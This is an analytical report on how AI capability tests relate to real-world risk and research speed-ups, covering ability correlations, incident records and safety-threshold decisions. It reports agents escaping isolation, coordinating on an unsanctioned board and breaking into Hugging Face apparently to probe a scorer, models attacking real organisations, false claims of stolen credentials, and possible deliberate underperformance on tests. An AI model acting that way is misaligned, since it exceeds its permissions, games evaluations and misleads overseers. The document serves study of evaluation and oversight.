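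Scores on tests of hazardous knowledge are just as strongly related to general capability, but the implication is the opposite. More capable models generally score higher on WMDP, the multiple-choice test of knowledge relevant to weapons, so the hazard grows with general capability unless developers intervene. A large jump on an index of general capability is therefore a good reason to repeat the biology and cyber tests. For a typical model, a WMDP score adds little information beyond a general capability score.

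The test is more informative when a model departs from the trend. If a model is strong elsewhere but scores far below the expected level on WMDP, its developer may have removed the knowledge, or the model may be refusing to answer or deliberately underperforming. Training the model on a few good examples could help an evaluator tell these explanations apart. Small gaps are normal because specific abilities vary. With a loading of 0.9, about one model in 20 would fall more than 0.7 standard deviations below its expected score by chance.

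*Safetywashing* predates reasoning models, and developers have since changed how they train models to refuse dangerous requests, so the correlations it reports may not hold for the models of late 2026. The method is easy to repeat, however, and anyone who introduces a new safety benchmark could publish its correlation with general ability.

### Why correlated abilities may not cause one another

Reasoning and hacking abilities could share a general factor because models improve at everything over time, even if reasoning ability doesn't produce hacking ability. If two scores each correlate at 0.9 with release date, and are otherwise unrelated, they correlate with each other at 0.81. Newer models have usually been trained with more compute, better data and more reinforcement learning, any of which could have improved both abilities separately.

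Models also aren't independent cases, because many were trained on the same web pages and many open models are modified versions of a few base models. A strength in one base model can reappear in dozens of models derived from it, which makes a coincidence look like a general rule. *CogBattery* checked for this by averaging the models within each of 23 families, and still found two dimensions.

Developers' choices also affect the correlations. A company that wants a model to do well on a popular leaderboard will improve it on all the leaderboard's tests, which raises the correlations among them. Choosing which models to release can lower correlations. If companies release only models that are excellent at either coding or writing, the two abilities may look negatively related among released models even if they are unrelated among all the models the companies trained.

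A developer could tell these explanations apart by training one copy of a model on programming, leaving another unchanged, and testing both on hacking. If only the trained copy improved, programming practice would be a cause, at least for that model and that kind of training. A dangerous ability can also grow when general benchmark scores do not. In the persuasion studies, selecting among a small model's draft replies made it much more persuasive without changing the model itself.

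### Abilities in combination

Most serious harms require several abilities at once. The agents that broke into Hugging Face in July 2026, for instance, needed other abilities besides skill at finding flaws. Suppose an act requires five abilities and a model uses each of them well enough on 80% of attempts. If the failures are independent, the model succeeds at all five on 0.8⁵, or about 33%, of attempts. If the failures always coincide because they have a common cause, such as losing track of the plan, it succeeds on 80%. If they never coincide, the five failure rates of 20% add up to 100% and the model never succeeds.

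Evaluators can't tell which of these cases applies from tests of each ability in isolation, or from factor analysis, which measures whether models that are better at one thing are also better at another. To find out whether a particular model's failures coincide on the same attempt, they have to test the whole sequence or record which parts fail together.

The correlations between abilities across models affect how many models have every ability an attacker needs. If 80% of models meet the standard for each of five abilities and the abilities are unrelated, 33% of models meet all five. If instead every pair of abilities correlates at 0.72 and each ability is normally distributed, about 60% do. A strong general factor therefore makes a capable model less likely to lack one crucial ability.

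Uneven profiles have the opposite effect. An agent that had to do all three of OpenAI's research tasks without help would succeed about 7% of the time if failures were independent, and at most 25% of the time in any case, because that is its success rate on the hardest task. Raising its success rate at monitoring training runs from 79% to 100% would increase the 7% only to about 9%, while raising its rate at writing code by the same amount, from 25% to 46%, would increase it to 13%. Progress on the weakest ability can therefore matter more than a rise in the average.

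### Precursors and substitutes

A precursor is an ability that a model must have before it can do something more dangerous. For example, a model that can't run commands and interpret the results can't take over a network by itself. Precursors are useful because evaluators can often test for them earlier and with fewer resources than for the harm itself, and later safety arguments may depend on them.

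Correlation is a poor way to find them. Imagine 40 models with the following results.

| | Has the dangerous ability | Lacks it |
|---|---|---|
| Has the precursor | 8 | 12 |
| Lacks the precursor | 0 | 20 |

None of the 20 models has the dangerous ability without the precursor, which is what we would expect from a true precursor. The correlation between the two is only 0.5 because many models have the precursor without the dangerous ability. The evidence for a true precursor is the empty cell in the table, where models with only the dangerous ability would appear. But with no exceptions among 20 models, the true rate of exceptions could still be as high as about 14% (a one-sided 95% limit). The 20 models may also be old or closely related, and a newer model could gain the dangerous ability without the precursor.

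A precursor may stop being necessary mainly because something else can substitute for it. A model that can't find new software flaws can use published ones against systems whose owners haven't installed the patches. A human accomplice can pass an identity check for the model, and a second model can supply a missing skill.

A tool that substitutes for a model's weak ability can sharply raise the danger without any change in the model. Suppose an attack has five steps, and the model succeeds 80% of the time at each of four steps but only 20% of the time at the fifth. If failures are independent, the whole attack succeeds about 8% of the time. If the attacker also has a tool that completes the fifth step on 70% of attempts, independently of the model, that step fails only when both the model and the tool fail. The step then succeeds 76% of the time and the whole attack 31%. An evaluator who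 tested the model without the tool would measure its weakest ability correctly but underestimate the chance of a successful attack by a factor of almost four.

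## Observations of AI systems in use

An evaluator can measure a model correctly and still misjudge its effects, because people may use it with tools, partners or amounts of time that the test left out. Real events and workplace records help check for this because they provide the outside results that criterion validity depends on. So far they point in opposite directions. AI agents did things in several break-ins that tests had not covered, but in everyday work inside AI companies, agents succeed less often than their benchmark scores seem to imply.

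### Break-ins by AI agents

In November 2025 Anthropic reported that a group it believed to be sponsored by the Chinese state had used Anthropic's Claude Code to try to spy on about 30 organisations, and that a small number of the break-ins succeeded. Anthropic estimated that the model did 80% to 90% of the work, from exploring networks to sorting stolen data, while people stepped in at four to six decision points in each operation.

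Tests from that period gave little reason to expect a model to do this alone. Claude Sonnet 4.5, which Anthropic released in the month it detected the campaign, had an 80% time horizon of 16 minutes on AISI's hacking tasks, and no model finished AISI's simulated company network until the following April. But in the campaign, human operators chose the targets and decided when to move to the next stage, so they supplied much of the planning that a model would otherwise have needed to do. The low scores of unassisted models were compatible with the campaign but a poor guide to what a skilled team could do with such a model.

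Anthropic also found that Claude sometimes claimed to have login details that didn't work, or presented public information as a secret discovery, so the operators had to check its results. Outsiders can't check Anthropic's figures in the same way, and some security researchers complained that the company had published too little technical evidence.

In July 2026, AI agents broke into Hugging Face while OpenAI was testing their hacking ability with its usual filters switched off. METR investigated and reported in August that about 1,200 agents, which were supposed to be isolated from one another, had exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files on a board that OpenAI had not sanctioned. About 700 of them joined the attack. METR thought the agents attacked mainly to find out how the evaluation's scorer worked, rather than to steal the answers.

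The attack combined several abilities that evaluators often test separately. Siddik reports that OpenAI and Hugging Face describe agents that escaped a restricted environment, collected credentials, moved between systems in two organisations and continued the operation for thousands of actions. The agents also shared what they learned with each other, which a test of one agent can't measure.

Whether agents share their progress can matter more than how many agents there are. Suppose an attack has four steps and an agent has a 10% chance of completing each. An agent working alone completes the attack about once in 10,000 tries. With 700 isolated agents, the chance that at least one completes it is about 7%. If the agents can pass on every completed step, success is almost certain, because at least one of the 700 will very likely complete each step. These figures assume that the agents' attempts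 are independent. Copies of one model tend to fail at the same things, so the real advantage of sharing would be smaller, but a single-agent score does not show how large it is.

The number of participants is also weak evidence of any one agent's propensity to attack. About 58% of the agents joined in, but they could read one another's messages, and a few early messages may have influenced hundreds of later decisions. The same agents might have behaved differently if the isolation had worked.

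By July, leading models were completing most of the steps in AISI's range, so it was unsurprising that agents could break into a weakly defended network. AISI had said it couldn't tell how a model would do against a well-defended one. The intrusion at Hugging Face reached a real company's network, not one built for the agents. Hugging Face noticed the intrusion and disclosed it four days before OpenAI concluded that its own agents were the likely source. One victim is too few to estimate how often this would happen elsewhere.

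Siddik reports that commercial models refused to analyse the attackers' code for Hugging Face's investigators because the models' safeguards couldn't distinguish an investigator from a criminal. A capability test with the safeguards switched off would have overstated how much those models could help the defenders.

On 30 July Anthropic disclosed that Claude Opus 4.7, Claude Mythos 5 and an internal model had broken into three real organisations during tests dating back to April. Malicious software from Mythos 5 ran on 15 systems. Siddik explains that another company supplied the test environment, and that the prompt described it as an offline simulation although it was connected to the internet.

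This accident gave unusually direct evidence of criterion validity, because the models were supposed to be solving capture-the-flag exercises and their skills worked on real systems that weren't built for the exercises. The accident is much weaker evidence of propensity, because a model that attacks a target after being told that everything is simulated may only be doing the exercise. An ordinary capture-the-flag score doesn't measure whether a model would notice that a target is real, or whether it would stop if it noticed.

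OpenAI and Anthropic learned of these breaches afterwards, and Siddik notes that neither company's account establishes how often they occur. AISI's experiment with live internet access does have a known number of runs, 122 across seven models, and some of those agents also took unsanctioned action against real people and organisations. Evaluators need a sample of this size to detect rare behaviour. If agents breach their instructions in 1% of runs, an evaluator has about a 10% chance of seeing a breach in ten runs and a 71% chance in 122. AISI's earlier range results often came from ten runs per model, which is too few to show that a model would stay within its instructions.

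### Success rates inside OpenAI and Google

AI companies' own researchers use agents all day, so their work records cover far more cases than the incidents do. OpenAI explained its method in September 2026. An AI classifier examined work sessions and judged whether the agent had succeeded at what the researcher asked. OpenAI grouped the tasks by how long a person would have taken, which it estimated rather than timed. In November, OpenAI published these success rates with an updated method:

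| Estimated human time | March 2026 | October 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| 2 to 4 hours | 23% | 46% |
| 4 to 8 hours | 13% | 35% |

The rates are less precise than they look. In September, OpenAI left out sessions whose outcome was uncertain. If 30 of 100 sessions succeed, 35 fail and 35 are uncertain, this method gives a success rate of 46%, but the true rate could be anywhere from 30% to 65%. OpenAI has not said how many sessions it left out.

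The mix of tasks can also change. OpenAI cautioned that part of the improvement may reflect which tasks researchers choose to delegate, as Infobae reports in *OpenAI reveló que sus agentes de inteligencia artificial ya completan casi la mitad de las tareas de investigación* (2026). For example, if agents succeed at 80% of clearly specified tasks and 20% of vague ones, and researchers increase the share of clear tasks from 40% to 60%, the overall success rate rises from 44% to 56% without any improvement in the model. Researchers who trust a new model may also give it harder work, in which case the success rate would understate the improvement.

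Human help makes the earlier figures harder to compare with benchmarks. In the six months before the September report, more than half of the successful four-to-eight-hour tasks involved at least one human intervention. Agents in METR's tests get no such help. OpenAI describes the November results as tasks that agents completed "on their own", but it had changed its method, so the two reports don't show how much the need for help has fallen.

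Researchers find the agents valuable despite the failures. Infobae reports that 27 of 28 OpenAI researchers in a survey would rather work with the newest internal model than with a mid-career engineer and a model from 2024. In October, the median researcher's agent usage was worth $2,400 a day at OpenAI's list prices. However, the pretraining researchers credited people with all the central ideas behind GPT-6 Astra. Some said they had developed ideas for GPT-6.2 Astra, released in November, in conversation with OpenAI's Codex. Others complained that agents lacked "research taste" and produced poor work that needed close review.

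Google also found that people remained necessary. Its *Gemini 4 Argon* (2026), the safety report for its newest flagship model, concludes that AI was automating some parts of AI research and development but had not significantly accelerated the whole process. Google also released a chart of success by task length, but it covers only one period, so it doesn't show a trend.

### Naam's comparison with benchmark forecasts

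In *The Real World vs the Graphs*, Naam uses these records to argue that benchmark-based forecasts greatly exaggerate what AI can do at work. He converts scores on the Epoch Capabilities Index into METR's time horizon using a rule of thumb that the 80% horizon doubles with every five points. A model 15 points ahead of another should therefore be able to do tasks eight times as long. He then compares the predicted task lengths with the lengths at which agents succeed 80% of the time inside the companies.

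Naam estimates that the real lengths are about nine minutes at Google and 16 minutes at OpenAI. The predicted lengths are 41 and 33 times as long, or roughly six and nine hours. *AI 2027*, a 2025 scenario of very rapid AI progress, overestimated the real lengths by more than 100 times. Naam had already raised OpenAI's figure to allow for faulty tools and for ambiguous or impossible requests, so these problems can't easily account for the gap.

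The two quantities measure different people's time, though. METR's task lengths come from skilled people who are often new to the code. Naam acknowledges that specialists were thought to be as much as ten times faster, but replies that the gaps are far larger than tenfold. However, if the companies' estimates assume an employee who knows the systems well, a tenfold correction would shrink the gap from 33-fold to about threefold at OpenAI and from 41-fold to about fourfold at Google. Nobody has timed the same people on both sets of tasks, so the right correction is unknown.

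The tasks differ as well, because researchers delegate whatever they need done, whether or not a program could score it. Even small changes in the tasks matter. METR said in January 2026 that replacing some of its tasks had slightly changed the quantity it was estimating. Part of Naam's comparison is also with a prediction rather than a measurement. The longest 80% horizon he cites from METR itself is Claude Mythos Preview's four hours, 15 times his figure for OpenAI.

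Naam's most important claim for forecasting is that the gap is widening, because the 80% horizon inside OpenAI grew slowly from June to October. That conclusion depends heavily on the chosen success rate. The table below applies METR's formula to OpenAI's published rates for March and October, assuming typical task lengths of 2.8 and 5.7 hours for the two groups. This rough check uses only two points for each month and makes none of Naam's adjustments.

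| Success rate | Horizon in March | Horizon in October | Implied doubling time |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 51 minutes | 2 hours 13 minutes | 5 months |
| 80% | 13 minutes | 16 minutes | 19 months |

In the work data, the 50% time horizon (the task length at which agents succeed half the time) grows almost as fast as in METR's benchmark results, but the 80% horizon hardly grows, as Naam found. The 80% figures are much less reliable because they are extrapolated from tasks that take hours to tasks that take minutes. If agents had succeeded at 30% of the longer tasks in October instead of 35%, the estimated 80% horizon would have more than doubled, to 36 minutes, even though the agents had done worse. Success rates on short tasks, collected by the same method each month, would be a better test of Naam's claim.

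Benjamin Todd, the founder of the careers organisation 80,000 Hours, anticipated part of this argument in an earlier essay on METR's chart. He pointed out that models did worse on METR's messier tasks but improved on them at a similar rate. If that is also true of real work, benchmarks show the rate of progress correctly but suggest that models will reach a given capability earlier than they will. A constant 33-fold gap amounts to about five doublings, or a delay of 20 months if the horizon doubles every four months. The figures at 50% success fit Todd's view better than Naam's, although none of METR's original tasks was as messy as new research.

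Naam makes a stronger case about how well agents perform now. A manager who took a nine-hour prediction literally and left an agent unsupervised for a day would often be disappointed. His evidence is weaker against the claim that agents are improving quickly, because OpenAI's own success rates at least doubled in seven months.

### More code than finished software

Researchers outside the AI companies have studied what happens to agents' work after it is produced. Demirer, Musolff and Yang found that AI raised coding activity by up to 180% but software releases by only 30%, with no corresponding increase in downloads (summarised by MIT Sloan, September 2026).

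This gap could exist even if the agents are good at coding. Suppose that writing code takes 36% of the time needed to release a program and becomes 2.8 times faster. If design, testing and everything else take as long as before, the total time falls by 23%, enough for 30% more releases. A coding benchmark could therefore measure coding well but poorly predict how much software people finish. The flat downloads suggest a further limit, since more releases may not mean more software that people want.

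*Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?* (Kirgis et al., 2026) evaluated research that agents running Claude Opus 4.8 produced on questions from two unpublished papers. The agents did all the engineering, but the papers' original authors rejected both results. Repeating one case with GPT-5.6 Sol led to a similar outcome. This fits METR's finding that models do worse at judgment than at coding. Two cases are too few to estimate a failure rate, and the original authors may have preferred their own approach to the question. But a test that checked only whether the code ran would have missed what they objected to.

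The evidence from Anthropic gives more support to the view that AI speeds up AI research. According to Naam, METR examined the company's internal data and estimated that its capability index had risen 1.9 times as fast after October 2025 as before. METR judged that AI-assisted research probably accounted for most of the acceleration by October 2026. The economists Alex Imas and Luis Garicano found that faster growth in spending and other inputs appeared to explain much of it. These explanations overlap, because a company that spends more on computing power can also run more agents. Output of finished software has grown slowly elsewhere, but METR could still be right about Anthropic, because an AI company can redesign its whole research process around agents.

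### Why tests can miss dangers and overstate usefulness

An agent that fails most of the time can be a serious threat even if it is a mediocre assistant. If an agent succeeds on a quarter of its attempts, an attacker who can make 20 independent attempts without being caught has a 99.7% chance of at least one success. A researcher who gives the same agent a three-hour task has to check the result, then do the task personally if the agent failed. If checking takes 45 minutes, the researcher still spends three hours on average, so the agent saves no time. At OpenAI's October success rate of 46%, it saves the researcher about a fifth of the time.

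An attacker also knows at once whether a break-in worked, while a researcher can get a result that looks finished but is worthless. Checking that result takes an expert's time, which the agent was often supposed to save.

Selection widens the contrast between the incident record and OpenAI's work data. An attempted intrusion becomes an incident only when an agent gains unauthorized access, and thousands of failed attempts may never come to light, whereas OpenAI's data include failures. The two records would therefore look different even if they came from the same agents.

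The incidents also depended on things other than skill. Isolation between agents failed at OpenAI, and Anthropic's test environment was connected to the internet by mistake. Even a perfect measurement of hacking ability would not have predicted either failure. The tests missed both behaviour and the security of the test environment, so the incidents don't show that scores for individual skills were too low.

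Some dangerous projects, such as long covert campaigns, are more like research than like the Hugging Face intrusion. Today's agents are weak at open-ended work, which is a reason to expect them to do worse at these projects than their coding scores suggest. That weakness is much less reassuring about attacks that an agent can easily repeat until one works.

### Companies as their own examiners

Almost all of this evidence comes from companies that report on themselves and choose what to publish. Business Today's *Gemini 4 Argon explained* lists Google's examples of Argon's work, including a 40% cut in the resources that some quantum algorithms need and changes that freed more than 300 tebibytes of data-centre memory. These achievements may be real, but Google selected them, and nobody can calculate a success rate without knowing how many projects Argon attempted.

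Critics' evidence can be selective too. iDNES.cz's *Gemini 4 míří k uživatelům* (2026) relays a Bloomberg report that some Google employees doubted whether Argon's benchmark results matched its real ability, particularly in building websites and apps. Schoon's *Google stands by Gemini 4 performance as some claim it 'struggles' in real-world use* (2026) reports that Google defended the model's performance. A few employees' experience is a reason to test the model on ordinary programming work, but it can't establish how often the model fails. Mowshowitz, reviewing the safety report in *Gemini 4 Argon*, objects that Google switched between older models in its comparisons so that Argon always came out ahead.

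Companies can benefit from reporting either high or low results. Strong results attract customers and investors, while weak results on automated research can help a company argue that its model doesn't need stricter safeguards. Outsiders therefore can't correct for self-interest by assuming that every published figure is too high.

Naam says that Anthropic made METR redact the most compelling evidence from its report on Anthropic. He based his own analysis largely on OpenAI because it had released the most detailed data. Public evidence about AI at work therefore depends heavily on OpenAI's staff, tasks and classifier.

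Better records need not reveal trade secrets. For security tests, Siddik recommends that evaluators define the scope, list the tools and network connections available to the agent, check those connections before the run, and keep full logs. Evaluators could also publish how many comparable runs ended without a breach. For data on AI use at work, a company could have outside experts grade a random sample of sessions, including the uncertain ones, and pay people to do some of the same tasks while being timed.

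## Forecasts and safety decisions based on test results

A developer has to decide how to secure and release a model before anyone has seen how people will use it, so the decision depends on a forecast, even when the developer presents the decision as based only on test scores.

### Forecasts checked against outcomes

Forecasts of test scores have often been too low. On METR's original trend, models would have reached a 40-hour time horizon in late 2028 at the soonest. Recent models reportedly reached it by November 2026, about two years early, although METR had changed its tasks in the meantime. The Forecasting Research Institute, which regularly surveys AI experts and superforecasters, said in 2026 that recent benchmark results suggested its median expert was substantially underestimating progress.

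The AI Futures Project, which published the scenario *AI 2027*, graded its predictions for 2025 and estimated that progress on the quantitative measures had run at roughly 65% of the predicted pace. By November 2026, at least one measure appeared to be ahead of the predictions. Mowshowitz's *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* puts the speed-up that METR found in Anthropic's research several months ahead of the scenario.

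Effects are harder to forecast because the forecaster has to estimate what real-world change a score implies. Forecasts of the biology trial's results tested only this step, because the models already existed and nobody had to predict their scores. The median forecast of how many novices would succeed with a model was still about five times too high.

AI's effects can also exceed expectations. Mowshowitz reports that Ryan Greenblatt of Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation, had expected AI to speed up AI research by 1.15 to 1.3 times in 2026, whereas METR's estimate for Anthropic is about 2 times. But METR's estimate depends heavily on benchmark scores, so it doesn't test a forecast about effects independently of benchmarks.

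Evaluators could judge how much to trust a new forecast if they had a long record of earlier ones. In *Declare and Justify*, Barnett and Thiergart (2024) doubt that evaluators will get such a record, because there may be few generations of models before a dangerous one. Both work at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, which has long warned that advanced AI could cause a catastrophe.

### The rule-out argument

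When a developer concludes from poor test results that a model is safe to release, and that it can safely keep training until the next test, it relies on an argument like this:

1. The test covers the abilities that the harm requires, so a model that fails the test can't cause the harm.
2. The evaluators elicited the model's full ability.
3. Simpler precursor abilities will appear before the dangerous one.
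4. The gap between the model's present ability and the dangerous level will last until the next test.

A decision about the present model relies only on premises 1 and 2, but a decision to continue training relies on all four. If a developer is 95% sure of each premise and the premises are independent, it can be only about 81% sure that all four hold.

The first premise is that a model can't cause the harm unless it can succeed on the test. Barnett and Thiergart point out that this fails if there is a route to the harm that the evaluators didn't think of. The route that OpenAI's agents took into Hugging Face, for example, involved sharing what they learned, so an evaluator who tested agents one at a time would have missed it. The premise could at least be justified for misuse by people, since evaluators could work with experts until they know the threats as well as an attacker does. Barnett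 and Thiergart see no way to justify it for a model acting on its own, which might find routes that no person would consider.

The second premise has been wrong by large margins. *What AI evaluations for preventing catastrophic risks can and cannot do* (Barnett and Thiergart, 2024) gives the example of CyberSecEval 2, a hacking benchmark on which GPT-4 Turbo exploited only 5% of one class of memory flaws. With a better harness from a project called Naptime, the same model exploited 71% in one attempt and all of them in several. A developer who had relied on the first result would have greatly underestimated the model's hacking ability.

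Barnett and Thiergart conclude from cases like this that evaluations can establish a lower limit on ability but never an upper one. That is too strong for misuse, as they partly concede. An evaluator can rule out misuse without finding the model's absolute limit, but must get more out of the model than an attacker could. Evaluators can have that advantage if they can fine-tune a version without safety training while attackers have only monitored access. They lose it when someone steals the weights or the developer publishes them, and they may never have had it over a well-funded state. Their argument is much stronger for a model acting on its own, because the model might use abilities that no evaluator knew how to elicit.

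The third premise has some support in cyber-offence. Claude Opus 4.6 completed half the steps in AISI's simulated company network before any model completed all of them. But Mythos Preview completed all of them only about two months after Opus 4.6 came out. Barnett and Thiergart also describe a case with no warning, in which one cause, such as a new training method, produces the precursor and the dangerous ability together. The strong correlations between models' abilities make this plausible.

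The fourth premise involves a calculation that developers could publish. If h is the model's measured time horizon, H the horizon at which it would become dangerous and T the doubling time, the margin lasts

T × log₂(H / h)

Suppose a model has a horizon of four hours and the harm requires a horizon, H, of 32 hours. The margin is three doublings, which would take 21 months if the horizon doubles every seven months but only 11 months if it doubles every 3.6 months. If better elicitation would have raised the measured horizon to 16 hours, only one doubling remains, which would take less than four months at the faster rate. So an error in the second premise also shortens the margin in the fourth. H is the hardest number to estimate because nobody knows how long a horizon most harms require.

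Barnett and Thiergart want regulators to make developers list such assumptions and justify them to outside experts. Developers would have to stop building high-risk systems unless the assumptions held with very high probability. They think many of the assumptions can't currently be justified, so the rule would stop much of the work on frontier models. Regulators who don't want to stop that work could still require the list. It would let outsiders see whether a developer had tested a model with a weak harness, or had assumed a two-year margin based on an outdated trend.

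### Astra and Mythos 5

On 7 August 2026, OpenAI said it "cannot rule out" that its unreleased model GPT-6 Astra would reach the Critical level for cyber-offence in its Preparedness Framework, and it paused internal work on Astra that didn't meet stricter controls. On 1 September, in *Path to Astra*, it named Astra its first model at that level. Two days later, it began releasing the model to selected customers. The public version refuses advanced cyber requests, and OpenAI said it would limit the full cyber abilities to a small group of testers, according to Axios.

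The August statement didn't require proof that Astra was dangerous. If further tests had placed the model below Critical, the downside would have been a few weeks of restricted work. Waiting for proof could have left a dangerous model poorly guarded.

A developer that releases a model below a threshold can argue that the model lacks the ability. OpenAI gave up that argument with the September designation, so its case for release depended on its safeguards. Even a perfect hacking test doesn't measure whether those safeguards work.

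Anthropic made a different kind of judgment about biological and chemical weapons. Its CB-1 threshold covers known weapons, and its CB-2 threshold covers novel ones. In June 2026 the company said that Mythos 5 without safeguards "can significantly uplift well-resourced threat actors", but judged that the model had not crossed CB-2. Both can be true because a model can help an expert team considerably without enabling it to create something new. But no public laboratory trial has tested experienced biologists, so there is little evidence for distinguishing the two. Judging that a model has not crossed a threshold is also a weaker claim than ruling it out. Under the standard OpenAI used in August, Anthropic would have had to ask whether it could rule out that Mythos 5 had crossed CB-2.

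ai.rud.is' *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026) describes how Anthropic retroactively worsened its assessment for known weapons after disclosing a gap in its classifiers that had gone unnoticed for eleven months. The gap was in the safeguards, and its discovery did not change the models' abilities, so no capability test would have revealed it.

### AI research at Anthropic

Anthropic defines its threshold for automated research by the pace of progress rather than by a score. Anthropic crosses it when AI speeds up the company's research enough to make two years of progress in one, according to Luisa Rodriguez's *Is Anthropic on the cusp of RSI?* (RSI is recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems build better AI systems). By then, Anthropic plans to have made its models harder to steal and to be monitoring everything that happens in its own AI development.

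No test of a model can show whether this has happened. Anthropic's risk report of February 2026 relied partly on a survey of its staff. METR (2026) reviewed the report in May and found that the report didn't adequately support its conclusion about automated research. METR objected to the survey's sample size, framing and coarse questions, and cited its own earlier research on how hard it is to get calibrated answers to such surveys.

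Even if staff accurately reported how much faster they work, overall progress would speed up by less, because a researcher who writes code four times as fast still has to wait for experiments to run. Redwood Research's *If Mythos actually made Anthropic employees 4x more productive*, written in the spring, estimated that a fourfold speed-up in staff work would make progress about 1.75 times as fast. Its best guess for the actual speed-up in staff work was only about 1.55 times.

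In August Anthropic still rated the risk from automated research as low, but with less confidence, because its best task-based tests were saturated. The company wrote that AI had made its research significantly faster, "but not yet by a factor of 2". Anthropic was less certain in the private version of the report, where its central estimate was just below two, according to *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026). It thought this estimate was more likely too high than too low, but that the true speed-up could plausibly exceed two. METR calculated a speed-up of 1.97 from one of the leading indicators in the private report.

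In September Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, called on the industry to slow down, and the system card for Claude Opus 5.5 gave the speed-up as 1.5 or more. METR staff worked at Anthropic from 12 August to 29 October, interviewed about 15 people and saw benchmark scores for unreleased models.

METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (5 November 2026) mainly measures progress with AECI, Anthropic's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index. The AECI scores of Anthropic's models have risen 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before (95% interval 1.5 to 2.8). Overall, METR thinks Anthropic is improving its models about twice as fast on well-specified tasks as it did from March 2024 to October 2025, but wouldn't be surprised by a figure nearer 1.3 or 3.

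The interval from 1.5 to 2.8 covers only the statistical uncertainty of one analysis. Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) lists results under other analytical choices, and the table shows them alongside Anthropic's own estimates.

| Basis | Speed-up |
|---|---|
| Anthropic's public risk report, August | less than 2 |
| Anthropic's private risk report, August | just below 2 |
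| Opus 5.5 system card, September | at least 1.5 |
| Haiku 5.5 system card | 1.7 |
| METR, Anthropic's models including unreleased ones | 1.9 |
| METR, models from all developers included | 1.4 |
| METR, range across alternative analyses | 1.1 to 2.9 |

METR says the drop to 1.4 may be because Anthropic's earlier figures were too low, or because its models are less tuned to benchmarks than its competitors' are. The difference between 1.7 and 1.9 comes from including recent unreleased models. According to The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?*, three of them finished training between July and October. Someone with access only to released models would have had much weaker evidence of an acceleration.

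METR is confident that faster growth in training compute didn't cause the acceleration. Anthropic uses more compute every year, but its compute use hasn't grown faster to match the acceleration. METR attributes perhaps 80% of the present acceleration to the use of AI in research, but calls this figure substantially uncertain. It thinks other factors played a large role when the acceleration began in late 2025.

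Staff reports are again the weakest part of the case. In informal polls, employees said on average that the newest internal model made them about 12 times as productive. Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026) notes that METR treated the polls as very weak evidence because people answered with little effort and individual gains don't add up to the same gain for the company. METR also warned that the index may exaggerate the improvement because it covers tasks that are easy to check, and that growth from 2023 to 2025 may have been unusually slow.

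### Whether two means two

An estimate of 1.9 doesn't settle whether Anthropic has crossed a threshold of two, even if the estimate is exactly right. The threshold concerns the speed-up that AI causes, which Benzinga's *Anthropic Raises AI Risk Concerns* (2026) describes as a comparison with how fast the research would move without AI. METR's measurement compares two periods, so part of the difference may have other causes. If AI accounts for 80% of the added speed, its contribution is 0.8 × 0.9 = 0.72, and the speed-up from AI is about 1.7.

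But Anthropic's researchers were already using AI before October 2025. If it made them 15% faster then, the speed-up compared with having no AI is 1.15 × 1.72, or 1.98. If it made them 20% faster, the speed-up is 2.06. Whether Anthropic has crossed its own threshold therefore depends on a small difference in what is assumed about the earlier period.

METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agrees that catastrophic risks from the models of mid-July were low, but finds it plausible that those models had already crossed the early-warning threshold. According to KSL's *Anthropic rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls, research group says*, METR also concluded that the public version of Anthropic's report "overall understates" the acceleration of AI development. METR's Ajeya Cotra went further and said that, from her reading,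 Anthropic appeared to have crossed the threshold.

Anthropic then reached the same conclusion on different grounds. *Derived from Lagging Indicators* (Zinner, 2026) compares two of the company's documents. In the system card for Claude Mythos 5.2, dated 9 November, Anthropic wrote that it didn't consider this model to have met the threshold, "though this assessment is uncertain". In a stock-market filing the next day, the company said that it had met the threshold, citing its rate of progress and what it expected from future models.

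The two statements are compatible because one is about a model and the other is about a trajectory. Acting on the trajectory is also more cautious. A company that waited until a finished model had demonstrably doubled the company's pace would already have used that model for months, and the safeguards need to be in place before then. The drawback is that the determination depends on a forecast, which carries the same uncertainty as past forecasts.

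Meeting the threshold doesn't mean that progress will keep accelerating. *Updates from METR report* (Davidson, 2026) separates when AI will take over AI research from whether progress would then speed up without limit, two questions that commentators tend to merge. Davidson now expects AI to take over this research sooner, because it is better at the work and improving faster than he had thought. Acceleration without limit would depend on a loop in which better models supply more research labour, the labour adds to total research effort, and the effort produces better models. The evidence for the first link is strong, but the second is less certain because more labour may achieve little without more computing power for experiments. A doubling of the pace of progress without faster growth in compute rules out the strictest version of this objection, but Davidson thinks compute could still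 become the limit later.

METR saw no evidence of a major bottleneck in the next 12 months. It isn't confident in this finding, because its understanding changed several times as it received more detailed information. Anthropic also redacted the analysis of bottlenecks, so outsiders can't judge how close any of them might be.

### Scores or inside judgment

The advantage of tying a threshold to a score is that the developer commits to it before knowing the result, and others can check whether the developer kept to it. Anthropic's threshold for AI research lacks this advantage. The company could have said in advance that it would act once its index grew twice as fast as in a stated earlier period.

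Such a rule would still have been ambiguous in November. The best estimate, 1.9, is just below two, and the interval extends well to either side of two. The developer would have to specify whether the best estimate, the lower end or the upper end counts. If it must act unless it can exclude a doubling, the November result would trigger the safeguards. If it must act only once a doubling is established, it could wait until the lower end passes two. The developer would also have to fix the method of analysis, since METR's estimates ranged from 1.1 to 2.9 under reasonable alternative methods.

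Setting the rule in advance would remove much of this discretion, but it wouldn't make the index a better measure of the risk. A developer could also slow the measured growth by leaving out unreleased models or adding benchmarks on which its models improve slowly.

Experts with inside access can take account of what the index leaves out. METR compared scores with interviews, compute records and internal documents and found that the public report had understated the acceleration. Outsiders could not have found this from published scores alone.

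Readers have to take much of this judgment on trust, however, because Anthropic redacted what METR called "a majority of the evidence we found most informative". Chan and Huamani report in *Anthropic is rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls* that METR's own team had some disagreements. METR accepts no payment, but it depends on developers for access and free use of their models.

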